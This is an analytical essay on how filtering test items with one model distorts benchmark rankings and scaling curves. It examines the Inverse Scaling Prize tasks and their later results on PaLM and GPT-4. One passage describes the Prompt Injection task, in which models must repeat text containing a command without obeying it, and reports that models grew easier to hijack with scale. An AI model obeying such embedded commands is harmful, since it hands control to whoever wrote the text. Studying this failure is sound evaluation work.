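Random reshuffling can't easily explain this. It would push the top models down, since they can't go up, but it would also push some lower-ranked models up. However, we can't tell from a fall of several places how many points a model lost. Seven of the models scored between 89.1% and 90.8% on the full MNLI set, so even a small penalty could drop one of them below several others.

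The SNLI results from Le Bras and colleagues help measure the effect in accuracy points. The columns show accuracy after filtering with ESIM (an older design), with BERT, and with RoBERTa.

| Model tested | No filter | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |

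RoBERTa leads BERT by 9.6 points when BERT is the filter model, but by only 5.6 when RoBERTa is. If being the filter model lowers each model's score by the same amount and nothing else changes the gap, that amount is 2 points.

Even that estimate may be too high. Switching from the BERT filter to the RoBERTa filter lowers ESIM+ELMo's score by 2.3 points, BERT's by 4.8 and RoBERTa's by 8.8. BERT loses more than ESIM+ELMo even though BERT is no longer the filter model, so stronger models seem to lose more from this switch whether or not they share the filter's base model. That general pattern could account for much of the change in RoBERTa's lead. The three training sets also differ, but size alone explains little, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset as small as the RoBERTa-filtered one.

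RoBERTa leads BERT in every column by more than its original 1.3 points. The filters removed many items that both models get right, so the items on which they differ make up a larger share of those that remain.

### Questions written to fool a model

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI and on AdversarialQA, the questions from *Beat the AI*. The writers for Adversarial NLI tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two.

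About half of the models scored at chance on the first round, and the stronger ones did much better. On the later rounds, most models scored at chance, but the largest DeBERTa models did better and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. This copy of RoBERTa-Large had trained only on MNLI and SNLI, while the copies the writers faced had also trained on earlier adversarial questions. Its low score suggests that the weakness came largely from the shared pretrained base rather than the details of fine-tuning.

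AdversarialQA showed broadly the same pattern. Questions written against stronger models were harder for all the models and seemed slightly harder still for the model they were written against. But only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had been used to create adversarial questions in either dataset, and Phang and colleagues didn't draw a firm conclusion about bias.

### From rankings to scaling curves

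A filter can create inverse scaling only if it lowers the scores of larger models in a family more than those of smaller ones. A family can fall in rank against other families without this happening. If a RoBERTa filter lowered the score of every RoBERTa size by 5 points, each model would drop in the rankings, but RoBERTa's scaling curve would keep its slope.

The 18 models form nine pairs, each with a smaller and a larger related model, so the experiment could show whether a filter based on the larger one narrows or reverses the performance gap between them. Phang and colleagues didn't analyse it this way. Many of the pairs differ only about threefold in size, from 100 million to 340 million parameters, compared with a 500-fold range for the GPT-3 models tested on TruthfulQA. Nearly all the models are fine-tuned classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels, and GPT-3 was not among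 them.

Le Bras and colleagues came closest to testing a whole family of models. They filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using representations from EfficientNet-B7, the largest of the four EfficientNet image-recognition models in the table.

| Model | Full ImageNet | Filtered with B7 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (smallest) | 76.3% | 50.2% | 26.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 57.3% | 24.4 |
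| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 21.5 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 63.5% | 20.9 |

The largest model lost the least, even though the filter used its representations to choose which images to keep. The gap between B0 and B7 grew from 8.1 to 13.3 points, so filtering on the largest model in a family doesn't always flatten the family's curve, let alone reverse it.

This is weak evidence about TruthfulQA, though. The B7 copy that supplied the representations had trained on only a fifth of ImageNet's training images, so it was probably weaker than the fully trained B7 in the table, and the filter may in effect belong further left on the curve. Le Bras and colleagues also retrained every model on filtered images, which changed both the training and the test data.

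A harsher filter on images didn't produce a decline either. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues made ImageNet-A (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) by downloading labelled photographs and deleting those that a pair of ResNet-50 classifiers got right. They also deleted any photograph for which either classifier assigned more than 15% confidence to the correct label. The filter cut 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 8,925, from which they eventually chose 80 by hand.

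*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) included ImageNet-A in a study of 204 classifiers. Models less accurate on ordinary ImageNet than ResNet-50, the filter model, scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5%, with 200 possible labels). Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute this change in slope mostly to the filtering.

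RoBERTa scored below weaker models on Adversarial NLI. That is hardly possible here, because guessing among 200 labels already gives almost zero accuracy.

### Filters built on recent language models

Modern language models also score lower when they belong to the same family as a filter model. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, and models had to judge whether each one contained an error. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five filter models misjudged it, one each from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

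Burkert and colleagues then rescored all the models on items whose selection hadn't depended on a given family. They used a correlation measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best model on the grammar test reached only 0.36. Relative to the other models, Meta's gained 0.11 and those from DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07. Grok 4.20 and 4.3 also gained, although the only Grok model that had helped select items was the earlier Grok 4.1 Fast. A later model from the filter model's family is therefore not a fully independent check. But not every family showed the penalty, as Google's models gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01.

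A filter can also reverse the order of two model sizes when neither was the filter model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges. To remove questions that a model can answer from the four options alone, Ovcharov hid the question text and dropped those that Haiku got right in at least five of eight attempts. Without the question text, Haiku got 20.4% of the remaining 8,128 questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 got 51.5%.

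Two of the other models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. These are their scores without the question text:

| Items | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the filter (sample of 200) | 33.7% | 61.0% |
| Kept by the filter | 29.2% | 23.7% |
| Whole pool (estimated) | 31% | 36% |

The last row is the average of the first two, weighted by the share of items that the filter removed or kept. The larger model leads by about 5 points on the whole pool. On the filtered set it trails by 5.5 points, or nearly eight standard errors, so someone who had only that set would report inverse scaling.

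Neither Llama model gains much from reading the options in the filtered set. The 8B model picked option A on 92% of items, and A is correct on 29% of them. The 70B model chose the same option as Haiku about half the time, so removing the items Haiku answered correctly also removed many that the 70B model answered correctly. The 8B model agreed with Haiku only 18% of the time and lost much less. After Ovcharov subtracts the score each model would get from its position preferences alone, both are within 0.5 points of zero.

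The same mechanism shows up more weakly in the eleven models other than Llama 3.1 8B. Across these models, agreement with Haiku has a correlation of 0.58 with the difference between a model's scores on removed and kept items, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The Llama reversal occurred when the models guessed without seeing the question, which is not what the exam is meant to measure. When they saw the question, the 70B model still led on the kept items, 54.0% to 42.6%. The two models also come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.

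No published experiment appears to have used one model to filter a language test and then plotted the scores of every size in that model's family, before and after filtering. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compares several sizes per family on full and reduced tests, but it selects items using measures of quality rather than one model's errors, and larger models score higher on the selected items. The existing experiments show that a filter can flatten a trend and penalise relatives of the filter model, but not how large either effect would be across a family with as wide a range of sizes as GPT-3.

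## The Inverse Scaling Prize: choosing whole tasks because scores fell

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest that ran from June to October 2022 and paid people to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. It therefore selected whole tasks rather than single items. Its organisers knew that selection could mislead them and added several checks, which work better against some kinds of selection than others.

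### What entrants submitted

In the launch post, *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)*, the organisers offered one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each.

An entry consisted of prompts with their correct answers, a way of scoring them, and a plot of GPT-3's performance at various model sizes. The contest used four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Entrants also had to explain how they made the data and why they expected inverse scaling. Under the reviewers' rubric, a task deserved no prize if its trend on public models was flat, very bumpy or upward.

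McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the contest, received 50 submissions in the first round and 49 in the second. They awarded 11 third prizes, four in the first round and seven in the second, which was one more than planned. They awarded no second or grand prizes, largely because many entrants whose tasks showed falling scores didn't make a strong enough case that the failure would matter in the real world.

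Eleven winners from 99 submissions is one in nine, but the true number of candidates is unknown. The 99 may count some tasks twice, because entrants could improve a first-round task and submit it again, but it leaves out every idea that somebody tested on GPT-3 and dropped because the scores rose. At a separate hackathon, run by Apart Research in December 2022, one team tried three tasks (counting letters, chaining premises and solving equations) and found inverse scaling on one and U-shaped scaling on another. If a contest entrant had done the same and submitted only the task with falling scores, the reviewers would have seen one candidate instead of three.

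### Could entrants filter items by model answers?

The launch post lists several kinds of data that might expose inverse scaling, including "examples chosen to produce inverse scaling on a set of models". The post raises this as an open research question, not as advice to entrants, but its inclusion shows that the organisers had thought about item selection from the start.

The organisers also made it cheap to test drafts. They gave entrants ready-made notebooks for running GPT-3, GPT-2 and the smaller models in Meta's downloadable OPT family. They estimated that the $18 of free credit that came with an OpenAI account would pay for several runs of even a large dataset, and they gave more credit to everyone who applied. Without intending to cheat, an entrant could run a draft, see which items the largest model missed, write more like them, and run it again.

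To address filtering, the rubric required reviewers to judge whether the decline would reappear if somebody rebuilt the task from its description. A task deserved no prize if its examples might be so over-optimised for inverse scaling that they no longer represented the task described. The rubric allowed some exaggeration in ordinary accepted tasks, for which the decline only had to reappear "to a lesser extent". Only the grand prize required a rebuilt task to show a similar or stronger trend.

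It's unclear how much the reproducibility criterion counted in practice. McKenzie and colleagues list six qualities that reviewers scored from 1 to 5, and reproducibility is not one of them. They also don't report rebuilding any of the winning tasks.

Some tasks left less room for filtering than others. NeQA took an existing set of multiple-choice questions, kept those containing the word "is", and used a program to insert "not" after it. "A beagle is a type of" became "A beagle is not a type of", which makes "dog" the wrong answer. Anyone can repeat this on other questions. An author could still filter what the program produces, but a fixed rule is much easier to check than handwritten questions.

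### What each safeguard protects against

The contest required at least 300 items per task and recommended about 1,000. The organisers based these numbers on how many items it took to see a clear upward trend for GPT-3 on an ordinary test. The minimum protects against luck in which items an author wrote, but not against filtering, since 300 items picked from 3,000 for their falling scores will show a decline just as clearly as 300 unfiltered items from a task with real inverse scaling.

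Nine of the eleven winners had more than 900 items, while NeQA had 300 and Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging bets, had 315. A large item count can also be misleading. Modus Tollens asks whether a simple logical conclusion is correct, and the right answer to all 1,236 of its items is "Yes". A model that leans towards "No" on this kind of prompt gets nearly everything wrong, so accuracy is usually close to either 100% or 0%. The items therefore provide much less evidence of a trend than 1,236 independent ones would.

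Crowd workers checked the answers to a random sample of at least 50 items per task, because wrong labels alone can create inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a set of simple true-or-false questions with the labels swapped would almost certainly show it. The workers agreed with the labels on 98% to 100% of the items. A task with perfect agreement on 50 items could still have up to about 6% wrong labels (at 95% confidence), enough to explain a drop of a few points but not one of 30. The check also doesn't test whether the items are typical, because a filtered item can have a correct label.

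Another criterion was whether the items covered different phrasings and varieties of the task. This helps catch cases where an author found one wording that large models get wrong and built the whole dataset on it.

The main protection against selection on GPT-3 was a set of private models that entrants couldn't run. Anthropic supplied a family of plain language models and two fine-tuned versions of it, and DeepMind supplied the Gopher and Chinchilla families. McKenzie and colleagues say they used these models in case entrants had, intentionally or not, selected examples that fitted the quirks of one model series. Errors peculiar to GPT-3 and chance drops in its scores shouldn't reappear in the private models.

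This protection was weaker for tasks entered twice. After the first round, the organisers sent entrants their results on the private models along with the reviewers' comments, and two first-round winners later updated their datasets. The private models were no longer strictly held out for the updated versions, although the entrants still couldn't run them on new drafts.

As another check, which entrants couldn't have targeted, the organisers tested each size of Anthropic's models at 15 points during training. On NeQA, Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression, which asks a model to break a repeating pattern, models of every size got worse as they trained on more text. An entrant who picked items by comparing finished GPT-3 models would have had no direct way to produce that decline.

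### The winner's curse for slopes

The effect of choosing tasks by their trends depends on how noisy the measured trends are. Suppose that across all the tasks somebody might try, the true slopes are normally distributed, with a mean of +5 points per tenfold increase in model size and a standard deviation of 3. Each measured slope also has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. One task has a measured slope of −3, which is 8 points below average.

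The shrinkage factor is 3²/(3² + 3²), or one half, so only half of those 8 points should count. The expected true slope is therefore 5 − 4 = +1. The task appears to show inverse scaling, but larger models more likely than not do better on it.

Repeated measurements with independent errors reduce the noise. The table shows what to expect if the average of all the measurements is still −3.

| Measurements averaged | Noise in the average | Expected true slope | Chance that scores truly fall |
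|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1.0 | 32% |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1.4 | 85% |
| 9 | 1 | −2.2 | 99% |

A measured slope of −3 isn't very hard to find with noise of 3. If somebody tries 20 ideas from this population, the lowest measured slope will average about −2.9, and the true slope of that task will average about +1. Trying more ideas makes finding a task measured at −3 more likely, but it doesn't change the correction for that task.

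More items can remove only part of the noise. With 300 items, accuracy near 50%, and a straight line fitted through the four GPT-3 sizes, the random sampling of items gives the slope a standard error of about 1.4 points. With 1,000 items, it is about 0.8. The rest of the assumed noise of 3 would have to come from sources such as one model family's training text or its reaction to a particular prompt format. Even an unlimited number of items would only lower the expected true slope from +1 to about +0.5. Reducing the noise further requires testing other model families.

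The contest tested nine series from only six separately pretrained families, so the results aren't nine independent measurements. Three of the series are Anthropic's plain models and their two fine-tuned versions, and another two are GPT-3 and its fine-tuned version. Entrants could run three of the six families themselves. The standard for the private families was also modest, because the rubric accepted tasks that showed inverse scaling on "some" private models. If a task has a true slope of +1 and is tested on three private families, each with independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, at least one family will show falling scores 75% of the time, but all three will do so only 5% of the time.

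The assumed average of +5 matters as much as the noise. It might suit a random collection of tests, but contest entrants were looking for tasks where they had reason to expect a decline. If the true slopes of their ideas averaged zero, a task measured at −3 with noise of 3 would have an expected true slope of −1.5. A good explanation made before seeing the scores therefore justifies less shrinkage. The contest required an explanation but didn't ensure that entrants came up with it before plotting the scores. The rubric also favoured surprising results, and a decline that nobody would have predicted needs the most shrinkage.

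For most of the winning tasks, though, I doubt that measurement luck explains much. On most of these tasks, McKenzie and colleagues found the decline in the majority of model series. On Memo Trap, which asks for a famous saying with a changed ending, most series got worse with each increase in size. On Pattern Match Suppression, a lucky dip in GPT-3's accuracy can't explain the drop, because GPT-3 scored zero even at its smallest size, while every other series started above zero and the larger plain models all ended at zero.

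Repetitive Algebra is a more doubtful case. Its prompts list several solved equations with the same answer as the final question, then one with a different answer, to test whether the model copies the most recent answer. Scores fell with size for GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models, but OPT and the fine-tuned GPT-3 showed mostly U-shaped or ordinary scaling. The GPT-3 result is unlikely to be pure luck, since scores also fell in the two private families, Gopher and Anthropic's models. But screening tasks on OPT instead of GPT-3 might have missed this one.

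### Turning points just beyond the largest model

Held-out models can't correct for the limited range of scales sampled if they cover about the same range as the models used for selection. The largest private models used 0.4 to 1.7 times as much training compute as GPT-3-175B. If scores on a task fall up to that scale and rise beyond it, all of these model families can show a genuine decline, and extrapolating it would still give the wrong forecast for larger models.

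McKenzie and colleagues suggest that on some tasks small models guess, larger ones do an easier distractor task instead of the real one, and still larger ones may manage the real task. Scores on these tasks would fall and then rise as models grow. Choosing only tasks whose scores fall across the whole range of model sizes tested excludes those whose scores have already started to rise, but scores on many of the remaining tasks may soon do the same.

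Suppose there are 100 tasks on which scores start by falling, and no measurement noise. On 10 of them, scores never recover. The other 90 have turning points centred one tenfold step of compute before the end of the sampled range, with a standard deviation of one step. Scores will then fall throughout the range on about 24 tasks, including the 10 that never recover. Selecting those 24 raises the share of lasting declines from 10% to 41%, but about 12 of them will turn before compute grows another tenfold. Adding test items or another model family of the same size won't reveal which ones.

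The result depends on where the turning points lie. If the 90 turning points were spread evenly over the ten steps beyond the sampled range, all 100 tasks would pass the selection and only nine would turn within the next step. McKenzie and colleagues say nobody knows how to predict the scale at which a given task will turn, so neither assumption has much theoretical support.

The contest's results give some reason to think that several turning points were close. On NeQA and Hindsight Neglect, many model families start near chance and fall below it only at around 10^22 training FLOPs. GPT-3-175B used about 30 times that amount, so the results show these declines over roughly 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute, which is a short range for predicting the effect of another tenfold increase.

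Even within the tested range, scores can start to recover between two model sizes without the plot showing it. GPT-3-175B used 26 times as much compute as the next model down, GPT-3-6.7B, and the contest had no GPT-3 model in between. If scores fall and then rise at the same rate per tenfold increase in compute, the larger model will still score below the smaller one as long as the turn comes past the midpoint of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Scores could therefore have started to recover at a fifth of GPT-3-175B's compute, and the plot would still show only a decline. The two largest Chinchilla models differ in compute by a factor of 62, so their scores could have started to recover at about an eighth of the largest model's compute.

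OPT has four sizes above 10^22 FLOPs, while GPT-3 has only two. McKenzie and colleagues also saw early signs of recovery in OPT, whose scores rise slightly on Memo Trap at the largest sizes and show hints of a U shape on Hindsight Neglect. On Resisting Correction, which asks models to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes, they saw signs of a U shape in OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of these recoveries were small, and of those three families, only Chinchilla's largest model did better on Resisting Correction than its smallest. The first much larger family tested was Google's PaLM, whose biggest model used about eight times the compute of GPT-3-175B, and several of the declines reversed in PaLM.

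A trend can also reverse below the smallest model tested. In Prompt Injection, a model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command, without obeying the command. Models improve up to about 10^21 FLOPs and then get worse, so a family that starts above that point shows only the decline. An evaluator who had only very small models would have reported ordinary scaling and missed that models became easier to hijack with more compute.

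## What happened to the prize tasks on larger models

The largest model in Google's PaLM family has 540 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Gopher, the largest model in the contest at 280 billion. Training it took about four and a half times as much compute as training the largest Chinchilla model, the contest model trained with the most compute. Nobody had used PaLM to choose the tasks, so its scores can show whether the declines were real and whether they continued at larger scale.

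### Eleven tasks on four sizes of PaLM

Wei and colleagues ran all eleven tasks with the contest's own prompts and scoring, including three not yet described here. In Redefine, the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as π = 462, and the model must identify its first digit. In Sig Figs, the model must round a number to a given number of significant figures, and the wrong option rounds to that many decimal places instead. In Into the Unknown, the model must choose which of two facts would help answer a question, when one of them only repeats information from the prompt.

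The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for Prompt Injection, where it shows a loss and lower is better.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
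| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |

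The count of six U-shaped tasks, four inverse and one rising depends on labelling that is generous in some cases and strict in others. Of the six U-shaped tasks, only Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs end higher than they began. McKenzie and colleagues note that the largest PaLM model still does worse than a small one on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. On NeQA, it scores 3.7 points below the 1B model on 300 questions, which is less than one standard error, so the two models may be equally good. On Memo Trap, the gap is 14.4 points on 936 questions, or about six standard errors.

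The inverse label is equally imprecise. Redefine is the only task on which PaLM got worse between 62B and 540B. Into the Unknown was flat, and Pattern Match Suppression was already at zero and couldn't fall further. Prompt Injection improved, with its loss falling from 2.2 to 1.7.

PaLM-540B did better than PaLM-62B on eight of the eleven tasks, so extending the contest's downward trends by one more step would have predicted the wrong direction on most of them. But PaLM-540B still did worse than PaLM-1B on eight of the eleven, so scale had not solved most of the tasks, despite the U-shaped curves.

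There are only four model sizes, and for several tasks the evidence of recovery comes from the 540B model alone. The 1B model trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the first step up in size also brings nearly 20 times as much text. That step multiplies compute by about 150, while each of the next two multiplies it by eight or nine.

### Four versions of one result

The number of reversals changed every time Wei and colleagues revised the paper, mostly because the prompts changed.

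| Version | Tasks | Called U-shaped | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | Altered |
| Second | 4 | 2 | The contest's own |
| Third | 11 | 10 | Apparently one added example on most second-round tasks |
| Final | 11 | 6 | The contest's own |

The first version covered only the four winners from the contest's first round. Its prompts always contained at least one worked example, listed the answer options, and had the model write its answer after the words "the answer is". Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected that these were no longer the tasks on which the contest had found inverse scaling. A worked example reveals a lot about how to do a task. For Hindsight Neglect, the number of examples instead fell from ten to three, although misleading examples cause the failure on that task.

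A later version from Wei and colleagues lists both sets of results, which support him. PaLM-540B scored 60% on NeQA with the altered prompt and 40% with the original, where guessing would score 50%. On Hindsight Neglect it scored 100% with three examples and 88% with ten. In the second version, Wei and colleagues returned to the contest's prompts and found two reversals, on Hindsight Neglect and on Quote Repetition, an early form of Resisting Correction. Perez accepted the new setup and said he found the result somewhat surprising, given how consistently other model families had declined.

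The third version added the second-round tasks and reported reversals on ten of the eleven tasks. It described its prompts as the contest's exact prompts. However, on eight of the nine tasks in its second-round table, the scores match those the final paper lists for prompts with one worked example added. That probably explains why the number of reversals fell from ten to six.

The second version treated NeQA as slightly inverse, with scores of 43%, 46%, 29% and 40%. The final paper calls the same curve U-shaped, without any new data. By that standard, the trend reverses on three of the four first-round tasks with unaltered prompts. The first version had also counted three, but with altered prompts.

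Whether performance recovered fully or only partly also depended on the choice of items. On Quote Repetition, PaLM-540B scored 100%, up from 81% at 62B. The entrants later updated this dataset, and the same model scored only 82.7% on the new version, Resisting Correction. The update may have broadened the task or made it harder, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### One example, or written-out reasoning

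In the final paper, Wei and colleagues tested the prompts that had distorted the first comparison as a separate experiment. They put one solved item, drawn at random from the same dataset, before each question. Scaling on all four tasks that they had labelled inverse then became U-shaped or flat. PaLM-540B's score rose from 0.1% to 24.4% on Pattern Match Suppression and from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine.

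The choice of example can matter a great deal. In another run, which used a single handwritten example for every question, Pattern Match Suppression fell back to 0.2% at 540B. With one example of either kind, the largest model was often not much better than the smallest.

Examples also had mixed effects on the models in the contest. McKenzie and colleagues gave Gopher, Chinchilla and Anthropic's plain models up to 72 examples. Trends improved on four tasks, including Modus Tollens and Prompt Injection. Scores still fell with size on Memo Trap for Anthropic's models and on Redefine for Gopher, and examples made every model worse on Sig Figs. A few examples improved scores on Resisting Correction, but very many lowered them.

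In chain-of-thought prompting, a model is told to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues tested it by adding an explanation to the handwritten example, so the run with the example alone is a fair control.

| PaLM-540B | Contest prompt | Bare example | Example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 40.0% | 61.7% | 89.0% |
| Into the Unknown | 36.7% | 47.5% | 83.4% |
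| Memo Trap | 40.2% | 65.9% | 82.5% |
| Modus Tollens | 76.0% | 78.4% | 99.9% |
| Redefine | 44.1% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1% | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Sig Figs | 59.9% | 72.8% | 43.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra | 90.6% | 79.3% | 64.5% |

On most tasks the large model could evidently do much better than its score with the contest prompt suggests. The exceptions are Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra, where reasoning made the model clearly worse.

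The trends across model sizes are harder to interpret than the scores at 540B. In the chain-of-thought runs, models had to write an answer that exactly matched the correct one, while in the other runs they only had to rank the correct option highest. PaLM-1B dropped from 96.1% to 0.8% on Resisting Correction when it was scored by exact match, almost certainly because it couldn't produce reasoning and an answer in the expected form. A curve that starts near zero for that reason will rise with model size regardless of how well the models understand the task. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about Redefine, where the upward trend comes partly from small models doing worse than before.

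Asking PaLM models to think step by step without showing them an example rarely helped. They often wrote nothing useful, and PaLM-540B scored 0.3% on Memo Trap. But it reached 95.4% on Modus Tollens, where it had no worked example whose "Yes" it could copy.

### Did the contest pick tasks that were about to turn?

When the first version appeared, one online commenter found it suspicious that the declines had lasted up to Gopher and then several had stopped at PaLM, which was only about twice as large. The commenter attributed this to adverse selection, in which a selection process favours candidates with a hidden flaw. Perhaps lasting inverse scaling is rare, temporary dips are common, and the contest picked dips that had not yet reversed on the models it used.

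As in the earlier example of 100 tasks with different turning points, this could happen even if every measured decline was real.

If entrants were in effect looking for whatever GPT-3 couldn't do, the scaling curves for many of the losing submissions should already have turned upward by Gopher's size, and the winners' curves should have turned slightly later. The organisers released the winners' datasets, so testing this would still require scaling curves for the other 88 submissions.

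The most useful chart would show the scale at which each submission reached its lowest score. Under adverse selection, these low points should be spread across the range of scales, with the winners' at the largest scale tested. If hardly any of the rejected tasks had scores that fell and then recovered with scale, that would be strong evidence against adverse selection. A count of rejections wouldn't settle the question, because reviewers also rejected tasks for being unimportant or unsurprising.

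U-shaped trends also occur outside the contest. Wei and colleagues mention three earlier examples from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks whose contributors weren't asked for inverse scaling. The three tasks are Persian idioms, identifying mathematical theorems, and TruthfulQA. But they were picked from the collection as examples, so they can't show how common such trends are.

### An easier task in the way

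Adverse selection explains which tasks won, but not why a score would fall and then rise as models get larger. Wei and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues both point to distractor tasks, which are easier than the intended task and lead to the wrong answer. On their account, small models guess, mid-sized models do the distractor task, and large models do the intended one.

NeQA is a good place to see this at work. Its questions have two options, and inserting "not" swaps which one is correct. Let a be the share of the original questions that a model can answer, and n the share of the time that it takes account of the "not". If the two are independent, its score on the negated questions is:

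a × n + (1 − a) × (1 − n)

A model that ignores every "not" and answers 70% of the original questions correctly scores 30% on the negated versions. If it learns more facts and its accuracy on the originals rises to 90%, its score on the negated versions drops to 10%. At that accuracy, it would score 50% if it took half of the negations into account, and 90% if it did so for all of them. While n, the share of negations it takes into account, is below one half, learning more facts lowers the score, and the score can rise only if n grows fast enough to outweigh this loss.

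NeQA's creators later measured question answering and understanding of negation separately. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose steadily with scale, while understanding of negation stayed low and then rose sharply past a certain scale. Combining the two curves gave the trend on NeQA.

PaLM's results allow a rough check if we assume that writing out the reasoning makes a model take account of every "not". The chain-of-thought score then estimates a at 53% for the 8B model, 69% for 62B and 89% for 540B. From these values and the scores on the contest's prompts, the formula gives an n of about zero for PaLM-62B and about 37% for PaLM-540B. For the 8B model, a is so close to one half that n hardly affects the score. With the bare handwritten example, n would be about 5% for 62B and 65% for 540B.

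On this reading, PaLM-62B scored 17 points lower than PaLM-8B because it knew more. The estimate is crude, since written reasoning may also help a model recall facts, but it suggests that PaLM-540B was still ignoring most negations when it was given no example, and that its rise from 29% to 40% was the start of a recovery.

The three-stage story fits Hindsight Neglect best, with scores near 50%, then 20%, then 88%, and fits some of the other tasks less well. PaLM-1B got 92.6% on Resisting Correction, so it wasn't guessing. A small model can easily copy a sentence, typo included, and errors start when a larger model has learned how the sentence should read. PaLM-1B also scored well above chance on Redefine, but it scored far below chance on Pattern Match Suppression, so it was already continuing the pattern there.

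McKenzie and colleagues put Resisting Correction, Redefine, Memo Trap and Prompt Injection in a separate group, in which text the model learned in training competes with instructions in the prompt. They think trends in this group are harder to predict, because larger models might learn when to follow the prompt, or training might strengthen the habits that compete with it.

### Observations that separate the explanations

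Measurement noise alone is the easiest explanation to reject. If the contest had only collected tasks on which GPT-3 did worse by chance as it grew, scores in a new model family should mostly rise from the start. Instead, PaLM's performance fell over some part of its size range on ten of the eleven tasks, and on Modus Tollens it dropped from 100% to zero. The organisers had already found declines in the private model families they checked.

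Pythia, another model family that the contest didn't use, gives similar results. According to *Emergent inabilities?*, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got worse on eight tasks as it trained. On Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap, Pattern Match Suppression and both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, performance fell more during training for larger Pythia models than for smaller ones.

Adverse selection is still consistent with this evidence, because under that explanation the declines were real. It is also compatible with distractors causing the declines. If many tasks contain a distractor, the distractors will cause many curves to dip, with low points at different scales. A contest that rewards falling scores on the largest models available will then select tasks whose low points are near or beyond the scale of those models, which explains why so many of the winners' scores began to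 rise soon afterwards.

The distractor account and adverse selection lead to different predictions for a task chosen without looking at any scores. If someone writes a new task with a built-in distractor and tests it on every size of a model family, scores should dip under the distractor account, but adverse selection alone gives no reason to expect a dip. If researchers measured the two component skills on a smaller family, as with NeQA, they could also try to predict the turning point before testing the larger models. A successful prediction would be much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to the curve afterwards. Wei and colleagues call their account speculative and warn that testing the distractor task alone would be an imperfect check, because the distractor task and the true task may also affect each other.

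Neither explanation accounts for the model size at which PaLM's scores began to improve. On Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction, its scores were lowest at 8B and had risen by 62B. PaLM-62B used slightly less training compute than GPT-3-175B and about half as much as the largest Chinchilla model. It still scored 57.7% on Modus Tollens, while the larger models from the families tested in the contest scored near zero.

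So these recoveries began inside the range that the contest had already covered. Something other than scale must have helped, perhaps PaLM's training text. Wei and colleagues used the contest's prompts, so an easier format isn't the reason. This suggests a second kind of adverse selection, by model family. Entrants had to show falling scores on GPT-3, and if PaLM had been the public family instead, Modus Tollens might never have looked like inverse scaling. A task is also unlikely to have a single turning point across families, which makes the end of a decline even harder to forecast from one family.

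### GPT-4 and the tasks that stayed down

After the contest, McKenzie and colleagues received scores on five of the tasks for GPT-4 and for an early fine-tuned version of it. They did not know GPT-4's training compute, so its place on a scaling curve is unknown.

Both versions got nearly everything right on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, and did well on Into the Unknown, one of the tasks on which PaLM had not recovered. They got some answers right on Pattern Match Suppression, where most large models got none. For Hindsight Neglect, the organisers cite OpenAI's results, in which accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again at GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4.

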